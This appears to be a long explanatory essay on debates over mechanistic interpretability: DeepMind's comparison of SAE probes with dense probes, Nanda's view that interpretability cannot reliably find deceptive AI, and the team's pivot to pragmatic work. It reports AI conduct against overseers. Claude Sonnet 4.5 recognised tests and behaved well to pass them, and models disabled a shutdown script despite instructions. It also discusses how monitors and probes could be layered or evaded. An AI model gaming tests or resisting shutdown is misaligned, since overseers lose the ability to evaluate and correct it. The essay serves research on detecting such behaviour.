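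The team compared dense probes with sparse SAE probes. A dense probe is an ordinary linear probe that can use all the activations at one layer. A sparse SAE probe can use only a few latents, which are the items in the SAE's dictionary. The team expected the dense probe to do better on familiar data because it is trained specifically for this task, but thought the sparse probe might do better on new data.

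They reasoned that some patterns predict the label only in the training data. If the harmless prompts there happen to contain more question marks, a dense probe can learn to rely on question marks, then fail on data without that pattern. A probe restricted to a few meaningful concepts, such as danger or violence, should be less likely to make this kind of mistake.

The opposite happened. The team scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations to find out how much relevant information the SAE had lost.

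| | Training data | Unseen data of the same kind | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense probe, AUROC | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Drop when using the original SAE's reconstruction | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Drop when using the fine-tuned SAE's reconstruction | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstructions barely lowered the score on familiar data, but on new data the original SAE lowered it to about 0.95. This raised the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a harmful one from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20.

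Probes on a single latent did much worse than the dense probe and could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on unseen data of the same kind, but did distinctly worse out of distribution. The detailed results are somewhat more favorable to SAEs than this summary. Five or more latents closed most of the gap, and the best single latent from an improved SAE sometimes came close. But the sparse probes never showed the advantage on new data that was the reason for trying them.

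The original SAEs may have done worse than the dense probe because they were trained on general text and not on the model's chat replies. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned them on chat data, which closed about half the gap. Training new SAEs on chat data from scratch made little further difference.

The team could not say exactly why the sparse probes underperformed. Harmful intent, as the datasets define it, may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would work poorly. The SAEs may also have missed the relevant concepts or learned them badly, which better training might fix. Or the SAEs may represent misleading patterns as neatly as real ones, so that limiting a probe to a few latents does not stop it from relying on the misleading ones. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true.

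### Other evidence for and against SAEs

The result fits a much broader study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They used 113 classification datasets and tested probes under four difficult conditions: very little training data, one class much rarer than the other, corrupted labels, and a change in the kind of data between training and testing. For each problem, they picked the best of several standard methods on validation data, then repeated the choice with SAE probes among the options. Adding SAE probes brought no consistent improvement. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also co-authored this paper, so it isn't fully independent of the DeepMind result.

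*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead researchers' account of the work, describes how promising results kept disappearing when they improved the baseline. SAE probes that used only the last token beat standard last-token methods 2.2% of the time. SAE probes that combined information from the whole text beat those same methods 19.6% of the time, but the figure fell to 8.7% once the researchers allowed a standard probe to use the whole text too. Newer SAE designs reconstruct activations more accurately but showed no statistically significant improvement on these tasks.

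A commenter objected that even an ideal SAE might fail this test, because the researchers had used the same layer for every task and because some tasks may depend on many small concepts when the probe is allowed only a few. The first objection is fair, though a reply to the comment called the choice of layer unlikely to make a big difference. The second limits what the study can show about how faithfully SAEs describe a model, but it doesn't make them better classifiers. Anthropic researchers did find a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. Those probes combined information from the whole prompt, though, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that such probes do not consistently beat standard ones that can do the same.

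SAEs have done better when people did not know what they were looking for. While preparing its data, the DeepMind team noticed that a latent for question marks was one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team corrected this and other flaws, which probably helped the dense probe that then beat the SAEs. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by looking at the texts that most strongly activated ordinary probes, so the SAEs mainly made such flaws easier to notice.

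Nanda gave 80,000 Hours two further examples. In one study, researchers used SAEs to generate hypotheses about why people click on some headlines and not others, and this worked better, faster and more cheaply than existing methods. In the other example, an exercise run by Anthropic, teams looked for a hidden goal in a model. A team with access to an SAE won, and its member in New York finished before the colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. But Sam Marks of Anthropic, who led the exercise, later reported that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative. Discovery is still the best case for SAEs, but researchers have to compare SAEs with simple methods there too.

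### Whether the result counts against interpretability as a whole

Marks disagreed with the DeepMind team about what its test had shown. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into human concepts, a probe using a few of those concepts might not generalise better than a dense one. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. He therefore saw the negative result as evidence about the limits of interpretability in general, in a setting where he had little reason to expect it to help. He also said that a linear probe used only as a classifier should count as a non-interpretability baseline, because it isn't being used to understand anything.

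Nanda replied that the experiment was only one of his reasons for losing confidence in SAEs. He said that several other attempts to use them had failed, technical problems kept appearing, and most of the successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not have been so hard to find uses for them. He would have been content if SAEs had performed nearly as well as the probes, but he took the large gap as a sign that SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Arthur Conmy, another member of the team, said he had become more pessimistic about interpretability in general.

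Marks is right that the test provides little evidence about whether SAEs describe a model faithfully. But it is evidence against using them to detect things that people can already label, which is much of practical monitoring. It can't show that looking inside a model is pointless, because the winning method, a probe, also reads activations. To test that, researchers would have to compare the probe with, for example, another language model that reads only the prompt. The experiment also didn't involve tracing circuits, an area where *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a later defence of trying to understand models fully, reports progress towards simpler and more faithful explanations.

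Marks thought interpretability would be most valuable where nobody can collect data that isolates the problem. For instance, it may be hard to build a dataset that distinguishes a model that reports its own beliefs from one that reports its user's. He and his collaborators had tried a simpler version, in which a classifier meant to recognise people's professions also relied on their gender. They used SAE latents to remove the gender information without labelled examples of it. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, but not that harder versions would also have simple solutions.

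Two versions of Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay describe DeepMind's decision differently. In the newsletter version, they write that the company announced it was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability, whereas on the *AI Frontiers* website they write that DeepMind researchers were deprioritising sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the researchers' leading approach to it. The website version is much more accurate. Smith and colleagues wrote that they were deprioritising fundamental SAE research "for the moment" and would keep SAEs as a tool. They planned to move to other interpretability projects, such as comparing the internals of different models and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. But they also speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, and Nanda later said he had written the post slightly provocatively to encourage a shift.

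### Representation engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend a top-down alternative, representation engineering. Researchers start from a characteristic such as honesty, rather than from neurons or circuits, and look for the pattern of activity across many neurons that goes with it. They can then detect, strengthen or suppress the characteristic. According to the essay, Hendrycks and his colleagues have used the approach to make models more honest, more resistant to attacks and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects.

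In support of this approach, Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. They infer that how the components are organised matters more than any component on its own. This is a reasonable objection to studying neurons one at a time, but it is weaker against research on circuits, which is about how components work together.

In its simplest form, representation engineering is very close to linear probes and steering vectors. Researchers take the difference between the average activations with and without a characteristic, just as they do for a steering vector, and can also use it as a detector by measuring how far new activations point along it. However, a researcher who commented on the DeepMind post reported that directions from trained linear probes classified well but could not steer a model, whereas the difference between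 averages did both. Those results had appeared in the original paper on representation engineering.

DeepMind's experiment also supports the essay because the dense probe that beat the SAEs is a top-down method, which starts from a human concept and looks for it across a whole layer. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", and he was happy to call them interpretability. On the use of such methods, he and Hendrycks were closer than the essay's title, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, suggests.

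But the essay's own arguments also apply to representation engineering. Reducing a concept such as honesty to one or a few directions is a drastic compression, so it may also miss the unusual cases that matter most. The essay lists applications of representation engineering without comparing them with simpler methods, though it holds SAEs to that standard. Removing dangerous knowledge is a particularly doubtful example. Nanda argues that the techniques people call "unlearning" mostly suppress knowledge that is still in the model, where an attacker may be able to recover it. He was also cautious about his team's near-perfect probe scores, because hardly anyone had yet had a chance to try fooling such probes in real use.

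## What the DeepMind team conceded and what it still defends

In May 2025, the same month as Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay, Nanda published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Writing in a personal capacity, he rejected his earlier view that interpretability is a realistic route, or even the only one, to highly reliable safeguards against deceptive AI. Amodei's essay had prompted him to write, but he later added a correction and an apology because, on a closer reading, Amodei had not explicitly claimed that interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception.

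### Why interpretability can't rule out deception

Nanda used "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He thought interpretability would fall short of this partly because the tools miss things. Superposition spreads features across many neurons, SAEs leave some of the activations unexplained, and researchers can misread the features they find. Progress is also hard to measure, since nobody knows what is going on inside a model. Most of the best results come from toy models or older language models. Extending them to the newest ones would probably take a lot of work by other language models, which could make mistakes. A smart enough AI might also learn to organise its computations so that the tools can't read them, though Nanda thought this might be harder than faking outputs.

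Another problem is that models seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules. Nanda gave 80,000 Hours an example of the tail. When someone asks a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, it may look up the fact but also lean towards "basketball" because of the word "Jordan" or because basketball is a common sport. A full explanation would have to cover every such influence. Nanda guessed that deception would be in the clean part, but he couldn't be sure.

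The tail makes it very hard to prove that a model is not deceptive. In 2023 Nanda thought this would require explaining something like 99.9% of the model. Later he didn't know whether 90%, 99% or 99.99% would be enough. He was more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned.

If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they might get round this problem by running only that part and leaving out the rest, along with any deception hidden there. But they would have to understand it in a very strict sense, because an SAE's reconstruction can carry uninterpreted information in the exact strengths of its features, and parts that each make sense may still do something unexpected together.

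Nanda admitted that this was a very strong claim about future research and that he wasn't that confident in it. He made exceptions for a major change in how people train or interpret models and for huge numbers of AI researchers working on the problem.

### The case for a portfolio

Nanda didn't expect black-box methods to be highly reliable either, because a model can recognise a test or pretend to obey. He objected that people held these methods to a standard that interpretability also fails to meet. He also thought clever tricks could make them much stronger. For example, testers could edit a model's written reasoning to make it look as if the model had concluded that it wasn't being tested, or question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies.

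He therefore recommended combining several imperfect safeguards. Interpretability adds something even if it is no more accurate than the others, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose that a monitor reading the model's written reasoning misses 10% of dangerous cases and a probe misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent and either can raise the alarm, both fail in

0.1 × 0.2 = 2%

of cases. But if the probe misses everything the monitor misses, adding it achieves nothing.

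Nanda also suggested running a cheap probe first and calling a more expensive check only when the probe fires. This saves money, but a dangerous case now gets through if either one fails, which happens in

1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%

of cases. The arrangement needs a probe that almost never misses, even at the price of many false alarms.

Interpretability probably wasn't Nanda's first choice for the first very powerful systems. He thought monitoring written reasoning offered easier gains, which is close to the alternative Segerie had proposed in 2023. However, Nanda told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that he expected written reasoning to stay useful for perhaps one to three more years. He also kept part of his 2022 argument about mind-reading. He said that if he were trying to escape from a locked room, he would find it much harder to evade a good brain scan than somebody reading his notebook. He still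 thought this advantage depended on the model getting little feedback about whether it had evaded the scan.

Robert Wiblin introduced the interview by calling the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". Nanda said more mildly that the vision "just hasn't worked out very well", but that it had been right to see how far it could go. He had once thought interpretability had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, and now thought it had a high chance of being a "medium big deal".

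### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

In December 2025, the whole team announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working directly on problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. The paper's main example was Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them.

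Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector made from just two prompts, one saying roughly that the model was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. Subtracting the vector partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

The 8% is an imperfect estimate of how often Sonnet misbehaves when nobody is testing it, because the vector might contain concepts related to misalignment and so cause the bad behaviour itself. The DeepMind team didn't think this had happened, but said researchers must check for it. The result also depends on the choice of vector, because several others stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours tested. If researchers picked whichever vector produced the most misbehaviour, their choice would determine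 the result. The original 0% was still misleading, since the model was behaving well to pass the tests.

The example supports the old argument that good behaviour in a test may not distinguish a safe model from one that detects it is being tested. But it gives little support to ambitious reverse engineering. Lindsey's team had a very incomplete understanding of the model, and a vector from a single pair of prompts worked better than anything they got from SAEs. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that the field's pursuit of near-complete understanding had been basically useless here.

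The DeepMind team defines interpretability as understanding or explaining a model's behaviour, so it doesn't count the steering as interpretability. It calls this kind of work "model internals", because the researchers used activations mainly to control the model. The method closely resembles the representation engineering that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. The team now wants to work on anything that involves either a model's internals or an understanding of its behaviour, and says it doesn't much care whether people call this mechanistic interpretability.

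### Why the team changed course

Better AI models were one reason for the change. Researchers had theorised for years that a model might behave differently when it recognised a test, but they had rarely seen it happen before 2025. They had also become better at making "model organisms", which are models they train to have a hidden goal or another worrying property. Researchers can check their methods on these models because they already know which property each one was trained to have.

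The other reason was disappointment with ambitious work, including the team's own. Larger SAEs kept finding concepts that smaller ones had left in the reconstruction error, and the error didn't seem to be going away. When researchers disable one component of a network, others may compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled component did. Newer models also reason at length, use tools and hold long conversations, so researchers have much more to explain than a single prediction. Some groups had made progress on building models that are easier to interpret from the start, but the team saw no sign that this would become efficient enough for the most capable models.

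The team admitted making "significant tactical errors" in 2024, when it spent much of its time on SAEs. It had measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, but nobody knew how much a somewhat smaller error mattered in practice. The team learned far more from trying SAEs on tasks such as detecting harmful requests, where simple probes did better. It mentioned a partial exception, a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, though not when the data were only in English.

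### Proxy tasks and simple methods

To avoid repeating the mistake, the team now starts from what it calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would help make AGI safe, such as stopping future models from acting differently when someone tests them. Since nobody can study future models yet, the researchers choose a proxy task on a current model, such as suppressing Sonnet's awareness of tests. A proxy is good enough if success on it would make them believe they had got closer to the North Star.

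Researchers risk getting better at the proxy without getting closer to the goal. The team's example is a lie detector that works only when a model openly thinks "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such cases but fail to detect strategic deception.

A commenter on the post gave a more realistic case. Researchers can sometimes extract a secret by forcing a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is". This works well now, but smarter models may learn to expect it. The commenter therefore wanted to test methods on models that researchers had made aware of the trick. Someone replying accepted artificial models for narrow questions like this, but preferred real ones wherever they showed the behaviour.

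Two researchers supervised by the team, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, set out to train a model on data in which every example contained a misleading cue, without changing the data or letting the model learn the cue. After several failed attempts, they succeeded by removing the unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training. The same method can prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely.

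The team advises starting any task with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's reasoning, or using probes and steering vectors. Its example is an experiment in which a model solving maths problems learns that it will be shut down before it has finished. Models sometimes disabled the shutdown script even when instructed to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation.

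The team read the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. They ended the investigation without using interpretability tools on the model's internals. Palisade Research, which had designed the original experiment, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

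Segerie had this kind of case in mind when he said that another method would probably do better. The team also no longer believes that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour. It now thinks that both kinds of evidence can mislead, and that rigour comes from trying to disprove a hypothesis in several ways.

### What the team did not concede

Asked whether it was just giving up, the team answered "Maybe?" and conceded that it was giving up on complete reverse engineering. But it called ambitious reverse engineering one bet among several, couldn't rule out success with more time and investment, and did not say that such work was useless or should stop. It recommended that the marginal researcher work on safety-relevant tasks with modern models, because it thought they would probably achieve more that way.

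The team also defended much of what interpretability had produced. SAEs and related tools had helped researchers discover things they were not looking for, such as features that indicate whether a model recognises a person or place. When researchers changed these features, the model invented facts about unfamiliar subjects or refused to answer simple questions about familiar ones. The team still considered finding better methods a high priority, and would welcome even a very complex method if it beat simpler ones on an important task.

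Nanda sees a particular need for researchers who can explain alarming incidents. If a model puts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code, it may be malicious or just confused. He thinks developers won't respond properly unless somebody can make a rigorous case for what happened and why. The shutdown experiment shows that making this case may not require examining the model's internals, but a model's written reasoning won't always explain an incident so clearly.

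In its acknowledgements, the team particularly thanked Rohin Shah for "being right about many of these points well before we were". It also credited Shlegeris, Greenblatt, Marks, Potts and several others with making the points earlier and influencing its thinking. Shlegeris and Greenblatt had pressed Nanda on these points in the 2023 dialogue. The acknowledgements do not mention Segerie or Hendrycks.

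One comment under the post appears to be by Hendrycks, since its writer links to the 2025 essay and recalls leaving interpretability out of an earlier paper, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. The commenter thanked Nanda for changing course openly, but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the community for worshipping geniuses. So although Nanda and the critics now agree on many of the ambitious work's limits, they still disagree about whether it was worth trying.

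### Whether breakthroughs need a plan

A commenter called Richard objected, much as Ngo had in 2023, that the most important breakthroughs rarely have a theory of change in advance, citing Newton and Darwin. Richard worried that asking researchers to maximise their impact within ten years would steer them away from deep scientific questions. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from less ambitious steps, which could also greatly reduce the risk from AI.

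The team had anticipated the objection and wrote that it "might be true". Its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs, but they thought researchers already did too much of it because it is enjoyable. They suggested exploring freely for about two weeks, then looking for a task that would show whether the findings were real. Researchers could keep exploring after the two weeks, but should make that choice deliberately.

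David Bau, who leads an interpretability research group, answered the team in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) with the story of Galileo. Venetian glassmakers had learned to make lenses for spectacles, and Galileo used such lenses to build a telescope that made distant ships visible. He then pointed it at the sky, without a practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI now offers a similar chance to learn what thinking is, because it is a second example of intelligence, and one that people can take apart.

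A reader objected that Galileo was more than idly curious because he hoped the telescope would help settle the great questions of his time. Bau agreed and added a passage about Galileo's interest in whether the Earth orbits the Sun. With that change, the story fits the team's advice better, because Galileo's observations bore on a question he had in mind. The story is still a good argument against requiring a practical use in advance. But Bau has a broader aim than the DeepMind team, which says its talk of North Stars matters less to people who mainly want to understand networks.

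### Whether metrics crowd out understanding

Judging interpretability by results on tasks carries a further risk. A method can improve a safety metric without teaching anyone how the model works, and a real discovery may not beat a simple baseline. If only better metrics count as progress, researchers will stop trying to understand models but will still have the extra work of using their internals. For example, some newer tools use one language model to describe another's activations in words. These descriptions may be useful, but they can include thoughts that the describing model inferred and that the activations do not contain.

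The team responds that a proxy task can test understanding. The task can be as simple as predicting the effect of changing the prompt or the activations. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two models differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider. The researchers guessed that the base model could already do this but didn't do it at the right times. So they let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to reconsider. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which is good evidence for the guess.

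But it matters when researchers choose the task. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful along the way. Christina Lu led a project with him that began with the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is. The researchers explored for a month or two before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it, and only then asked whether strengthening it would make the model harder to jailbreak. The DeepMind team accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started with a task. The team thinks Lindsey's group can explore more freely because the group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models.

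### The case for continuing ambitious work

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* is the most direct defence of the older aim. A member of OpenAI's interpretability team published it as a personal opinion days after the DeepMind post. The writer compares pragmatic methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works, without knowing why the fix works or when it will fail. The writer argues that a deeper understanding would be more likely to carry over to very different future models, or at least to help developers see that a method was about to break.

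The writer also argues that ambitious work does have clear measures of progress. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the values their explanation predicts, then measure how much the model's performance drops. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest of these tests, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement.

Researchers have made progress towards simpler circuits. The circuit they found in GPT-2 for choosing "Mary" over "John" used more than two dozen attention heads, the parts that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so together they contain over 1,500. OpenAI's researchers can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. They do this by training new models that are easier to interpret, so the result doesn't yet show that anyone can explain an existing commercial model this way. The writer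 hopes to see a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

A commenter replied that full human understanding looks unattainable, because being certain of even one answer about a model would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. If the aim is only to give more reliable answers, the commenter did not see a clear difference from pragmatic interpretability. The commenter still supported most of the projects because they might provide new abilities and carry over better to different kinds of AI.

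Much of the remaining disagreement is about how soon research should produce results. The DeepMind team wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five. Another defender of ambitious work, commenting on the OpenAI researcher's post, would call an approach promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a method that will be useful in two years should probably be doing something useful now. He found it somewhat concerning when such a method performed worse than simple baselines, but accepted that it might still outperform them later.
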